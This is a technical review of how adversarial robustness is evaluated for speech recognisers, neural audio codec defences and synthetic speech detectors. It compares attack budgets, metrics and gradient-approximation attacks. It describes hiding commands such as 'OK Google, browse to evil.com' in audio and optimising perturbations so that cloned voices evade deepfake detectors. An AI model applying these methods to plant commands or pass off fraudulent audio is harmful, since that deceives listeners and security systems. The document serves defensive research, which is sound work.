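Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper transcribe "OK Google, browse to evil.com", using 17 recordings. This worked on 14 of them for the large model, at an average SNR of 27 dB. It worked on the same number for the tiny model, at 37 dB. (They say they counted only successes above 30 dB, which is hard to square with an average of 27.)

### One ε or one SNR

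A fixed ε allows relatively more noise in quiet recordings, whereas a fixed SNR scales the allowed noise with the recording's loudness. The table applies both rules to three recordings, with ε chosen to give an SNR of 27 dB on the middle one.

| Recording | rms level | SNR if ε is always 0.0022 | ε if the SNR is always 27 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.01 | 13 dB | 0.00045 |
| Medium | 0.05 | 27 dB | 0.0022 |
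| Loud | 0.2 | 39 dB | 0.0089 |

The choice between a fixed ε and a fixed signal-to-noise ratio matters more for some datasets than others. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attacked speech at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB and recorded the largest change to any sample in each clip. This averaged 0.034 (standard deviation 0.011) on LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook readings, and 0.044 (standard deviation 0.035) on Common Voice, which volunteers record on their own microphones. The wider spread suggests that recording levels vary much more in Common Voice, so a fixed ε would attack some of its clips much more strongly than others.

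A fixed ε better fits an attacker who plays noise from a loudspeaker at a set volume, without knowing how loudly people will talk. An attacker who edits a finished recording before uploading it can hide more noise under louder speech, so a fixed SNR fits better. In their 2021 paper on defending recognisers with random noise, Olivier and Raj preferred to fix the SNR. That seems right for digital attacks, because turning up a file's volume shouldn't change how robust a recogniser appears.

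The strength of an SNR budget also depends on the norm. *TransferBreaker*, the 2026 defence whose main tests use 27 dB, converts that SNR into a separate L∞ limit for each recording. Every perturbation within that limit also satisfies an L2 limit of 27 dB, but the reverse isn't true, because an L2 attacker can put most of the energy into a few moments. A 27 dB L2 budget therefore allows stronger attacks than a 27 dB L∞ budget.

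### Silence and clip length

Silence lowers a recording's average power without making the speech any quieter. Suppose speech with an rms level of r fills a fraction s of the clip and the rest is silent. An L∞ limit based on the whole clip's SNR is then

$$\epsilon = r\sqrt{s}\;10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$$

Adding three seconds of silence to a one-second command makes s equal to a quarter and halves ε. The recogniser would look more robust even though neither it nor the speech has changed. An L2 limit avoids this problem because silence adds nothing to the recording's norm and the attacker can keep the whole perturbation on the speech.

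Clip length causes trouble when the attack covers only part of a recording. Xie and colleagues attack live speech, so they add noise to a three-second stretch and measure the SNR over that stretch alone. If the speech is equally loud throughout a clip of length T, and the attack covers a length Tₐ, then

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{clip}} = \mathrm{SNR}_{\text{stretch}} + 10\log_{10}\frac{T}{T_a}$$

In a 12-second recording, their 20 dB attack would have an SNR of 26 dB over the whole clip. An L2 limit of 20 dB on the whole clip would let an attacker reach 14 dB in one three-second stretch. Evaluators should say which part of the recording they measured, and preferably leave out long silences.

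### Perturbations made on a public model

Many organisations fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the resulting model private. *TransferBreaker* tests whether an attacker can harm such a model with perturbations computed on the public one, without querying the private one. At 27 dB, these transferred perturbations raised the average WER from 16.4% to 92.6% across four recognisers and three languages. Ordinary adversarial training reduced this to 42.8%, and the paper's own defence, which trains partly on perturbations computed on the public model, reduced it to 27.8%.

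The sweep at 17, 22, 27, 32 and 37 dB covers Whisper Medium and wav2vec 2.0 in Polish. The paper reports that the defended models stay robust throughout, but it plots these results without listing the values. At 27 dB, its main results give WERs of 87% and 86% without the defence and 24% and 25% with it. Calculating an area under the curves would require reading the other points off the plot.

At 27 dB, the attacked speech scored 0.97 on STOI, the intelligibility measure used for denoisers, and 3.0 on PESQ, a speech-quality measure that runs from about −0.5 to 4.5. So the words are easy to follow, but listeners may notice the perturbation's steady hiss in the pauses. The scores were computed automatically on about four hours of Polish speech, without a listening test. They don't cover 17 dB, where the perturbation's norm can be about three times as large.

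The attack takes 50 steps, builds up momentum from earlier gradients and halves its step size when the loss stops improving. The paper compares it with several others at the same budget. These are WERs for the defended models, so a higher number means a stronger attack:

| Recogniser and language | 50-step attack | PGD, 1,000 steps | Adapted AutoAttack | 50 steps with random transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
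| Whisper Medium, Polish | 24.2% | 22.5% | 22.7% | 26.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0, Polish | 24.8% | 23.8% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| MMS, Polish | 17.2% | 17.0% | 16.3% | 18.6% |
| Whisper Medium, Portuguese | 21.7% | 25.3% | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese | 32.7% | 32.6% | 28.7% | 34.3% |
| MMS, Portuguese | 23.1% | 23.5% | 22.5% | 25.7% |

The 50-step attack beat PGD with 1,000 steps in four of the six cases. This is only weak evidence here that 50 steps are enough, because the WER is measured on a different model from the one the search attacks, and extra steps can then weaken the attack, as they did with the Speex codec. Randomly shifting, stretching or otherwise altering the audio at each step makes the perturbation less specific to the public model, and it strengthened the attack in all six cases. The gains are modest, as the paper says, but the main result for Whisper Medium in Portuguese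 is still at least 3.6 points too low.

### Why half of AutoAttack drops out

AutoAttack combines four attacks on classifiers, and *TransferBreaker* could adapt only two of them to transcripts. One of the omitted attacks uses a loss that compares the scores of the highest-ranked classes. A speech recogniser scores letters or pieces of words one position at a time, so it has no short list of whole transcripts to rank. The other omitted attack, FAB, looks for the nearest decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one label to another. An evaluator could count any departure from the perfect transcript as crossing such a boundary, but the departure might be only one letter.

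PGD with an adaptive step size needs only a loss, so it carries over directly. Square Attack, a random search that alters square patches of an image, also carries over. The adapted version alters patches of the sound's time-frequency grid, converts the result back to a waveform and keeps changes that raise the WER. The evaluation then takes the higher WER from the two attacks on each recording. This adaptation is reasonable but lacks the variety of attacks that makes AutoAttack a demanding test for image classifiers.

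### Transferred attacks are a weaker test

An attacker who has the private model's weights can still use any perturbation computed on the public model, so direct access cannot weaken the best possible attack. For the defended Whisper Medium in Polish, *TransferBreaker* reports a WER of 24% when the attacker has only the public model. The WER rises to 44% when the attacker trains a copy with the same defence on other data, 49% when the copy uses the same data, and 58% when the attacker has the private model itself.

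The defence's lead over ordinary adversarial training also depends on whether the attacker has access to the weights. Its average WER was 15 points lower under transferred attacks, but the two were within 0.6 points in all four cases tested under direct attacks. The defence is useful if the weights stay secret, but the 27.8% figure does not measure its worst-case robustness.

The success of transferred attacks also varies a lot with the choice of models. In Olivier and Raj's tests on older recognisers at 25 dB, WERs ranged from 14% to 121%, depending on which model they computed the perturbations on and which they attacked. A low WER may just mean that the evaluator picked a source model whose perturbations transfer poorly to the target.

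Direct access doesn't guarantee a strong attack, though. Xie and colleagues ran PGD with the whole recording and the model's gradients, and it reached a WER of 17% in 40 steps. Their own attack used only the first second of audio and a language model's prediction of what the speaker would say next, and it reached 36% with the same 20 dB budget. They describe PGD as a ceiling for gradient-based attacks, but it clearly failed to find stronger perturbations.

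### When the WER passes 100%

Whisper predicts each word partly from the words before it, so a small disturbance can make it repeat itself at length or produce fluent text that nobody said. In one *TransferBreaker* example, it transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. Recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, which label short slices of sound, more often break words into fragments, and each extra fragment counts as an added word. The original MMS model's WER reached 171% in Portuguese.

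A few long transcripts can dominate an average word error rate (WER). Suppose two models, both error-free before the attack, each transcribe ten attacked recordings of ten words. Model A gets four words wrong in every recording. Model B gets one word wrong in each of nine recordings, but gets stuck in a loop on the tenth and outputs 200 wrong words, a WER of 2,000%.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
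|---|---|---|
| Mean WER | 40% | 209% |
| Mean WER, each recording capped at 100% | 40% | 19% |
| Median WER | 40% | 10% |
| Recordings whose WER rose by at least 10 points | 100% | 100% |

Model B is five times worse by the plain mean WER but twice as good by the capped mean. Olivier and Raj capped WER at 100% in their 2021 paper, but their 2022 Whisper results go above 100%, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. Evaluators also need to apply the cap to each recording, because capping only the average would give model B a WER of 100%.

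Capping word error rate at 100% makes sense for measuring how much of the speech the recogniser lost, since it can't lose more than all of it. But capping also hides text the recogniser invented, which may do more harm than a blank transcript because a reader might believe it. The simplest solution is to publish both the capped and uncapped means, along with the number of recordings above 100%.

Xie and colleagues also count the share of recordings whose WER rises by at least 10 points, which stops short recordings from inflating the score. Their strongest attack produced a WER of 35.6% with all the words pooled and 49.6% as an average over recordings. The average is higher because three seconds of noise cover more of a short sentence than a long one. The attack raised the WER by at least 10 points on 76.5% of the recordings. This share doesn't measure how bad the damage is, as the last row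 of the table shows, so it works best alongside a mean.

### Choosing the range

A useful range of budgets starts where the attack barely harms any of the models and ends where it defeats all of them. The two L2 budgets in the 2022 Whisper study do not span such a range, because Whisper Tiny had already failed at 40 dB and Whisper Large still got more than half of its words right at 35 dB. In Olivier and Raj's 2021 tests, DeepSpeech 2 failed completely at 25 dB. Their defended models did not fail until somewhere between 10 and 15 dB, so a sweep that stopped at 20 dB would have missed the point where they failed.

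Small budgets matter because defences often reduce clean accuracy. Olivier and Raj protected Whisper Base by adding random noise to its input, which raised its clean WER from 3.4% to 9.6% but lowered its WER at 40 dB from 80.4% to 21.4%. The curves with and without the defence must therefore cross somewhere above 40 dB, and a range that starts at 40 dB would show only the defence's benefit.

The attack's goal also affects where the range should start. Olivier and Raj made Whisper Medium misidentify the spoken language with 30 attack steps at 45 dB, and its WER on Armenian and Lithuanian rose above 100%. An evaluator who tested only English might have thought 45 dB was harmless. The file format limits how small the budget can be. For speech with an rms level of 0.05, one quantisation step of 16-bit audio is about 64 dB below the speech, so saving the file would round away a perturbation with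 any smaller L∞ budget. At the other end of the range, a 0 dB budget is enough to silence the recording completely.

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues test 0 to 40 dB in steps of 10 dB, a range wide enough to catch most failures, but the steps are coarse. An evaluator can start with a wide sweep like this on a few dozen recordings, extend it until every model is nearly unaffected at one end and useless at the other, and then add budgets where the WER changes fastest. The final range should be the same for every model and settled before the models are compared.

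Only part of that range will matter for a given use, and the evaluator should mark it on the curve. Olivier and Raj suggest that noise at 20 dB is acceptable to listeners and that noise at 30 to 40 dB is roughly imperceptible, but they warn that both thresholds are approximate. If an attacker wants to get altered speech past an automatic moderator without listeners noticing, 30 dB and above is a sensible region to mark. The region should extend to much louder perturbations if the attacker only needs people to understand the words.

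Automatic quality scores can set the limit instead, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tried five L∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.02. Among those that kept three speech-quality scores above 2.5, it picked the one with the highest WER, which was 0.02, the largest it tried. On LibriSpeech at its usual level, an ε of 0.02 allows an SNR of about 10 dB, so the noise can be 20 dB louder than the loosest limit that Olivier and Raj would call imperceptible.

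## Neural audio codecs as a defence: one budget sweep under three attacks

Even a well-chosen range of budgets doesn't help if the attack can't get past the model's defence. Prescott and colleagues tested a neural audio codec as a defence, passing speech through it before the recogniser. They ran three attacks over largely the same budgets, and the codec looked far better under two of them than under the third.

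### How a codec blocks gradients

A neural codec is a compressor trained on recordings to represent sound with very little data. Its encoder turns each short slice of sound into a list of numbers. The codec replaces this list with the nearest entry in a fixed table, called a codebook. It then uses a second codebook to approximate the remaining error, a third to approximate the error left after that, and so on. A decoder turns the sum of the chosen entries back into a waveform.

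If E is the encoder, G the decoder and N the number of codebooks, then

$$r_1 = E(x),\qquad q_k = \text{entry nearest to } r_k,\qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k,\qquad \hat x = G\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{N} q_k\Big)$$

Using few codebooks discards fine detail, which may include an adversarial perturbation. Using many preserves the speech better, but may preserve the perturbation too.

Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, 0.37. The first codebook contains −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the second contains −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The codec picks 0.5, which leaves −0.13, then picks −0.1, so the sum is 0.4. Every encoder output between 0.25 and 0.45 gives the same sum, so the slope there is zero and PGD, which relies on slopes, has nothing to follow. But just below 0.25 the sum drops to 0.1, so a push slightly past that boundary would change the sound a lot.

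### Noise as a control

Prescott and colleagues attacked the base-sized versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on LibriSpeech recordings drawn about evenly across speakers. They used five L∞ budgets from 0.0001 to 0.02 and 100 steps per attack. They ran plain PGD on 1,000 recordings and the two slower attacks, which account for the codec, on 500 of those.

The first experiment used no codec and compared PGD with random noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The last two columns give PESQ speech-quality scores, using a version of the metric that gives an exact copy 4.64. The PESQ scores for PGD come from the attack on Whisper.

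| ε | Whisper WER, noise | Whisper WER, PGD | wav2vec 2.0 WER, noise | wav2vec 2.0 WER, PGD | PESQ, noise | PESQ, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 5.25% | 5.25% | 3.94% | 3.94% | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| 0.0001 | 5.28% | 6.75% | 3.89% | 5.77% | 4.64 | 4.63 |
| 0.001 | 5.21% | 38.46% | 3.89% | 10.06% | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| 0.005 | 5.51% | 76.78% | 4.02% | 17.38% | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| 0.01 | 5.60% | 82.09% | 4.43% | 23.23% | 2.23 | 2.16 |
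| 0.02 | 6.14% | 95.52% | 5.23% | 34.12% | 1.63 | 1.59 |

Noise and PGD have the same limit on every sample, so comparing them separates the effect of a perturbation's size from that of its pattern.

Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has less energy than a perturbation at the edge of the budget, so the match isn't exact. But noise at ε = 0.02 has an rms level of about 0.0115, which is more than any perturbation can have at ε = 0.01. Whisper's WER is 6% under that noise and 82% under PGD at ε = 0.01, so PGD does far more damage with less energy.

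Doing better than noise doesn't prove that PGD is a strong attack. In 2022, Olivier and Raj computed perturbations on the pretrained base version of wav2vec 2.0 and tested them on recognisers built from it. One recogniser's WER reached 49% at 30 dB and 96% at 20 dB. For peak-normalised speech with an rms level of about 0.1, 20 dB corresponds to ε = 0.01, where PGD reached only 23% in the 2026 study. The two experiments differ in other ways, but wav2vec 2.0's low curve is not good evidence that the model is robust.

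Judging by the quality scores, only the smaller budgets allow a discreet attack. PESQ is still above 4 at ε = 0.001, but it falls to just below 3 at 0.005, about 2.2 at 0.01 and 1.6 at 0.02. The audio is plainly degraded at 0.01. STOI, which measures intelligibility, is still 0.93 under PGD at 0.02, so a listener could probably follow the words through the noise. Three quarters of the range from 0 to 0.02 lies above 0.005, so an area computed over that range mostly describes attacks that sound noisy.

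### An attack that ignores the codec

The first of the three attacks is non-adaptive, meaning that it takes no account of the defence. Prescott and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on the recogniser alone and then passed the attacked recordings through a codec. They tested three neural codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, with between 2 and 32 codebooks. (A codebook doesn't carry the same amount of data in each codec. Six codebooks in EnCodec or DAC need 4.5 kilobits per second, about as much as 32 in Mimi.)

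At ε = 0.001, these settings cut Whisper's WER from 38% to between 9% and 11%. The older codecs Opus and MP3 cut it only to about 19%, even though MP3 used 8 kilobits per second. On wav2vec 2.0, Opus and MP3 raised the WER from 10% to about 17%, while the neural codecs lowered it to 5% or 6%.

In several cases, an intermediate number of codebooks worked best. With very few, the codec damaged the speech, and with many, it let more of the perturbation through. Noise, again used as a control, caused about as few errors as clean audio at every number of codebooks, so disturbing the codec was not enough on its own to make the recogniser fail.

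A developer could use the best depth from these results in a product, but the perturbations were not designed to survive the codec. Carlini and colleagues say that resisting attackers who don't know about a defence is a bare minimum and in no way suggests that the defence will withstand later attacks.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, show how misleading such a test can be. They re-examined an image classifier protected by JPEG compression and a second layer that blocks gradients. The classifier was 74% accurate under an attack computed without the defence, but 1% accurate under one that accounted for both parts.

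*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tested the reverse case, computing perturbations through a speaker verifier together with the filter that cleans its input. With the best of the paper's own filters, the perturbations stopped working once the filter was removed. Both results suggest that a perturbation often works best on the exact system the attacker computed it for.

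### Treating the codec as the identity

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Let C be the codec and u = C(x + δ) the waveform it passes to the recogniser. The gradient that PGD needs is

$$\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}\big(f(C(x+\delta)),y\big) = J_C^{\top}\,\nabla_u \mathcal{L}\big(f(u),y\big)$$

where J_C holds the slopes of every output sample of the codec with respect to every input sample. The codebooks make these slopes zero almost everywhere. The identity attack runs the real codec forwards but replaces J_C with the identity matrix when it computes the gradient. In other words, it assumes that raising one sample of the input raises the same sample of the output by the same amount. Prescott and colleagues averaged the loss over eight slightly jittered copies of the recording at each step.

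The shortcut comes from Athalye and colleagues, who found that an attack can still produce adversarial perturbations with inexact gradients if the approximation resembles the real function, though it often needs more steps. Carlini and colleagues recommend using the identity function as the approximation when a filter's output is close to its input.

The identity function is a poor approximation of a neural codec. The codec's output should sound like its input, but the two waveforms needn't match sample by sample. Each code also describes a slice of sound, about 13 milliseconds long in EnCodec, so changing one input sample either does nothing or changes hundreds of output samples.

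These are Whisper's WERs. The neural codecs use the same settings as before.

| Codec | Non-adaptive PGD, ε = 0.001 | Identity attack, ε = 0.005 | Identity attack, ε = 0.01 | Identity attack, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 104.7% | 107.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 32.6% | 55.1% |
| EnCodec, 6 codebooks | 10.5% | 7.1% | 11.2% | 24.7% |
| DAC, 6 codebooks | 11.1% | 7.0% | 8.7% | 16.1% |
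| Mimi, 32 codebooks | 8.9% | 7.0% | 10.8% | 23.2% |

Under the identity attack, the neural codecs appear to be an excellent defence. At ε = 0.005, undefended Whisper has a WER of 77% under PGD, and the codecs reduce it to 7%.

But the same table shows that the identity attack is too weak. For all three neural codecs, it did less damage at ε = 0.005 than the non-adaptive attack did at 0.001, although the attacker could have reused the non-adaptive attack's smaller perturbations. For DAC, it still did less damage at ε = 0.01, even with ten times the non-adaptive attack's budget. The two attacks used different numbers of recordings, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because the 95% confidence intervals at 0.001 and 0.005 don't overlap for any of the three codecs.

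The noise control supports the same conclusion. At ε = 0.005, the identity attack left Whisper's WER less than two points above its WER on clean speech without a codec. An attack that raised WER so little on an undefended model would seem no more effective than random noise.

The comparison with MP3 is also suspect. The identity attack did far more damage through MP3 than through the neural codecs, but perhaps only because the identity is a better approximation of MP3 than of the neural codecs. Ranking defences with this attack may therefore partly measure how well each one obscures its gradients.

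Evaluators still use the shortcut because exact gradients can take a lot of computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses it to attack detectors that first clean the audio with a diffusion model. Even with the shortcut, each averaged sample requires a full run of the cleaning process, and the paper left one slow defence out of its adaptive test.

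### Smoothing the codebooks

For their third attack, SoftVQ-PGD, Prescott and colleagues replaced the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all the entries in the codebook. Entry j of codebook k, written e with those subscripts, gets the weight

$$w_{k,j} = \frac{\exp\big(-\|r_k-e_{k,j}\|_2^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp\big(-\|r_k-e_{k,\ell}\|_2^2/\tau\big)}$$

so that closer entries count for more. The temperature τ sets how strongly the average favours the nearest entry. The smoothed codec has useful slopes, and PGD can follow them through the encoder, codebooks and decoder. The attack lowers τ from about 1.0 to 0.1 as it runs, which brings the smoothed codec closer to the real one. The final test always uses the real codec.

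SoftVQ-PGD generally did the most damage of the three attacks at ε = 0.005, and did much more than the other two when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks. The moderate depth that had looked best in the non-adaptive results mostly lost its advantage under this attack. WER often fell or levelled off as the number of codebooks grew, with some exceptions, such as DAC with Whisper.

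The SoftVQ-PGD results don't settle which depth is best, because the attack's strength may also vary with depth. In the earlier example with an encoder output of 0.37, a τ of 0.1 gives the nearest entry in the first codebook 77% of the weight. In the second codebook, where the entries are closer together, the weights are 33%, 36% and 31%, so the attack barely favours the nearest one. Later codebooks in a real codec also tend to encode smaller leftovers. Prescott and colleagues used one temperature schedule for every codec and depth, and they warn that its sharpness can vary and that their results are not worst cases. Part of the improvement with more codebooks may therefore come from the attack approximating the codec less accurately.

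The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because the identity attack skips the encoder and decoder as well as the codebooks, while SoftVQ-PGD uses the gradients of all three. An attack that used exact gradients for the encoder and decoder, and the identity only for the codebooks, would show how much the smoothing contributes.

SoftVQ-PGD might find still more errors if it ran the real codec in the forward pass and used the smoothed codec only to compute gradients. It currently uses the smoothed codec for both. Athalye and colleagues found that using an approximation in both directions was many times less effective than using it only for the gradient, or didn't work at all.

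*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) instead pushes the encoder's output away from its value on the clean recording, without using the codebooks. If the output moves far enough, the codes assigned afterwards change as well. In the earlier example, 0.37 would have to fall below 0.25. This attack needs no temperature schedule, so it would be a useful check on SoftVQ-PGD.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) built adaptive attacks against several image compressors. They broke the compressors that produced unrealistic pictures but had much more trouble with those that produced realistic ones, and they concluded that hidden gradients weren't the reason. Neural audio codecs also aim for realistic output, so some of their protection could be genuine, but the identity attack can't measure how much.

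### Watching the loss

Prescott and colleagues checked the identity attack by measuring how much each attack raised its own loss. The identity attack raised its loss only modestly, even at larger budgets, while SoftVQ-PGD raised its loss much more on both recognisers. PGD is designed to raise the loss, so a low WER is poor evidence of robustness when the loss barely rose.

A flat loss can mean either that the search is stuck or that the model is so robust that there is little to find. Here SoftVQ-PGD raised both its own loss and the real system's WER within the same budget, so the identity attack had clearly missed more harmful perturbations. The WER is necessary evidence because SoftVQ-PGD computes its loss through the smoothed codec, and that loss could rise without harming the real system. An evaluator can avoid this problem by recording the real system's loss at regular intervals during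 both attacks, which requires no extra gradients.

Pintor and colleagues turned several such checks into automatic tests. One asks whether the loss was still improving when the search stopped. For an attack that raises the loss, let B_k be the highest loss found up to step k. The test computes

$$D = \frac{B_K - B_{K-10}}{B_K - B_0}$$

and reports that the attack stopped too early if D is at least 1%. Suppose the best loss rises from 2.0 to 2.4 over the whole search and was 2.38 ten steps before the end. D is then 5%, so the attack needs more steps or a different step size.

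This test can't detect an attack that gets stuck early. If the loss rises from 2.00 to 2.02 in the first five steps and then stays there, D is zero and the search looks finished. Measuring total progress, as Prescott and colleagues did, would reveal the problem. More steps probably wouldn't have made their identity attack effective. The overall pattern stayed the same when they varied the number of steps, the number of jittered copies and the amount of jitter in trials on 50 recordings.

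Pintor and colleagues also test for gradients of exactly zero, which would flag the codebooks immediately, and for perturbations that fool a stand-in model but not the real system. They also check whether the search found a perturbation that worked but returned a later one that failed. When they wrote, the PGD code in four popular Python libraries returned the last perturbation, even if an earlier one had worked.

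### More budgets or a better attack

A robustness curve depends on both the model and the attack. Testing more budgets shows the curve's shape in finer detail but doesn't bring the measured WER closer to the worst case. Running the identity attack at 50 budgets instead of three would have produced a smooth curve that still made the neural codecs look more robust than they are. The confidence intervals would also mislead, because they measure how much the result depends on the choice of recordings. Testing more recordings would only narrow them around a WER that is too low.

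The codec study's design allows a rough estimate of how much computation each attack needs. Plain PGD needs the least, because the same perturbations serve every codec and depth. For 1,000 recordings, five budgets and two recognisers, running 100 steps each takes a million gradients. The adaptive attacks need a new search for each of the 27 combinations of codec and depth. With 500 recordings, the identity attack needs about 65 million gradients for three budgets, because it averages eight copies at every step. SoftVQ-PGD needs about 13.5 million for all five budgets, though each gradient probably takes longer to compute because it passes through the codec.

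Prescott and colleagues left the two smallest budgets out of the identity attack to save computing time. Those budgets allow the quietest perturbations, so they would matter most to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. An evaluator could first run every candidate attack on a few dozen recordings at one small and one large budget, drop any attack that barely changes the loss or does no better than noise, and then run the remaining attacks at every budget.

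## Synthetic speech detectors: counting only attacks that keep the speech intact

A synthetic speech detector decides whether a recording is genuine or machine-made. A fraudster with a cloned voice wants the detector to accept it as genuine, but the attack is useless if it garbles the words or changes the voice. Some evaluators therefore count an attack as successful only if it leaves the words and voice intact. This rule is sensible, but it can make a detector look safer as the attack budget grows.

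In *MixedTruth*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked two detectors with full access to each model. One was their own, TruMix, which assesses speech and background separately and sorts recordings into eight categories. The other was Nes2Net-X, an existing detector that only separates real from fake. They ran 20-step PGD at four L∞ budgets and AutoAttack at one, with 4,000 attacks per setting.

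They report five scores:

- **Misled:** the share of attacks that produce the verdict the attacker wants. For TruMix this means "real speech", with a real background if there is one. Mistaking which part is fake doesn't count. The definition covers only recordings that TruMix classified correctly before the attack.
- **Words kept:** one minus the word error rate, with a minimum of zero, when wav2vec 2.0 transcribes the attacked recording. The reference is the true transcript.
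- **Voice kept:** the similarity between the speaker's voice before and after the attack, according to a speaker verification model.
- **SNR:** the average over all attacks, successful or not.
- **Valid evasion:** the share of attacks that mislead the detector, score above 80% on both words and voice, and have an SNR of at least 20 dB.

| Attack | ε | TruMix misled | Words kept | Voice kept | Mean SNR | TruMix valid evasion | Nes2Net-X misled | Nes2Net-X valid evasion |
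|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0005 | 75.48% | 61.36% | 99.42% | 45.2 dB | 22.88% | 50.10% | 20.63% |
| PGD | 0.001 | 90.30% | 59.68% | 99.20% | 40.3 dB | 26.75% | 59.08% | 20.88% |
| PGD | 0.002 | 95.38% | 57.78% | 98.87% | 34.9 dB | 26.63% | 61.73% | 19.31% |
| PGD | 0.004 | 97.08% | 54.99% | 98.18% | 29.3 dB | 22.31% | 60.58% | 15.00% |
| AutoAttack | 0.002 | 99.18% | 56.65% | 98.17% | 33.3 dB | 26.44% | 87.03% | 19.44% |

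(The columns for words, voice and SNR are for TruMix.)

### Why valid evasions fall

PGD misleads TruMix more often as the attack budget grows, but the share of attacks that both evade detection and keep the speech intact falls from 26.63% at the second-largest budget to 22.31% at the largest. With 4,000 attacks at each budget, this drop is more than four standard errors.

The attack is optimized only to change the detector's output, and the evaluator checks the speech quality afterwards. PGD's objective doesn't penalize loud perturbations, so it uses whatever budget it has. Suppose a quiet recording has an rms level of 0.02. A perturbation at the edge of the budget has an SNR of 26 dB when ε is 0.001 and 14 dB when ε is 0.004. If both mislead the detector, only the first can count as a successful attack, because the second degrades the speech too much.

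The share of evasions that are valid falls from 30% at the smallest budget to 23% at the largest. At first, the extra evasions from a larger budget outweigh this fall. Between budgets of 0.002 and 0.004, however, PGD's evasion rate rises by less than two percentage points, which is too little to offset it.

An attacker could simply use the quieter perturbation. Let Qᵢ be the set of perturbations that pass the quality conditions on recording i, and tᵢ the verdict the attacker wants. The highest possible rate of valid evasion is

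$$V^{*}(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\delta\in Q_i,\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{C(x_i+\delta)=t_i\}$$

where a recording counts as zero if no perturbation qualifies. As with worst-case accuracy, a larger budget cannot help the detector, so if 26.75% is achievable at 0.001, it is achievable at 0.004 too.

### How many recordings could have passed

Zheng and colleagues conclude that changing a detector's verdict is much easier than changing it while keeping the speech intact. Their results are weak evidence for this, because many recordings may have failed the word test before the attack.

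At the smallest budget, the average SNR is 45 dB, yet wav2vec 2.0 transcribes only 61% of the words correctly. Making the budget eight times as large lowers that score by only six percentage points. Background sounds probably caused errors even without the attack, but the paper gives no word score for the unattacked recordings.

A separate test in the same paper adds to the doubt. Perturbations computed on another model left recordings with synthetic speech and a synthetic background at 35 dB, with a word score of 0.00%. A different attack on the same category left a word score of 18% at 7 dB. A much louder perturbation seems unlikely to preserve more words, so the scoring may have failed on some recordings.

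A better denominator would be the number of recordings that pass the word test without an attack. If 30% of recordings passed, for example, a valid evasion rate of 26.75% would mean the attack succeeded on 89% of the recordings where success was possible.

### Searching for attacks that pass

An attacker who wants to preserve the speech can build that into the search. To guarantee an SNR of 20 dB, it is enough to cap ε at a tenth of the recording's rms level. To preserve the words, the attacker can add a speech recogniser's loss to the detector's:

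$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{detector}}(x+\delta,\,t)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}}(x+\delta,\,w)$$

Here w is the correct transcript and λ sets the weight given to the words. Such a search might help wav2vec 2.0 transcribe recordings it got wrong before the attack. That would raise the score without making the speech clearer to people, so the evaluator should check the result with a different recogniser.

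There is some evidence that searching for quality helps. Zheng and colleagues also ran HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the detector's verdict. It finds a recording with the desired verdict, then moves it closer to the original. With 100 queries it misled TruMix nearly every time, but only 0.13% of the results were valid. With 5,000 queries, 9.75% were valid, even though HopSkipJump reduces the distance between waveforms and does not take the words into account.

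Quality and evasion don't always conflict. When *Beyond Waveform Robustness* removed the quality terms from its attack on a speech recogniser, the attack became weaker and the audio scored worse on an automatic quality measure. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) trains the speech generator itself to evade detectors and also reports better perceived quality, based partly on a test with 20 expert listeners.

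*Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) checks speech quality during the search for attacks. It tries chains of everyday processing, such as added echo followed by compression, and discards any chain that raises the word error rate (WER) to 15% or more or changes the voice too much. This check rejected 72% of 17,405 candidates before they reached the detector. The WER compares Whisper's transcripts from before and after processing, which is fairer than comparing with the true transcript because Whisper's ordinary mistakes mostly cancel out. However, the search used only eight recordings, and its 100 largest score changes all made genuine speech look fake, which an attacker might also want in order to discredit a real recording.

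### Averaging over budgets

Filtering out invalid attacks after they are run distorts any average over budgets. At ε = 0.04, the perturbation would be about 20 dB louder than at 0.004, and nearly every PGD attack would fail the SNR test. If an evaluator added that budget and found no valid evasions, the average evasion rate would fall even though the detector hadn't changed.

| Detector | Mean of the four published rates | Mean with 0% added at ε = 0.04 | Four budgets, best rate carried forward | Five budgets, best rate carried forward |
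|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruMix | 24.6% | 19.7% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Nes2Net-X | 19.0% | 15.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% |

Testing a larger budget makes both detectors look safer, and extending the range far enough would bring the average close to zero. Carrying the best rate forward to larger budgets, as in the earlier fix for rising curves, prevents this.

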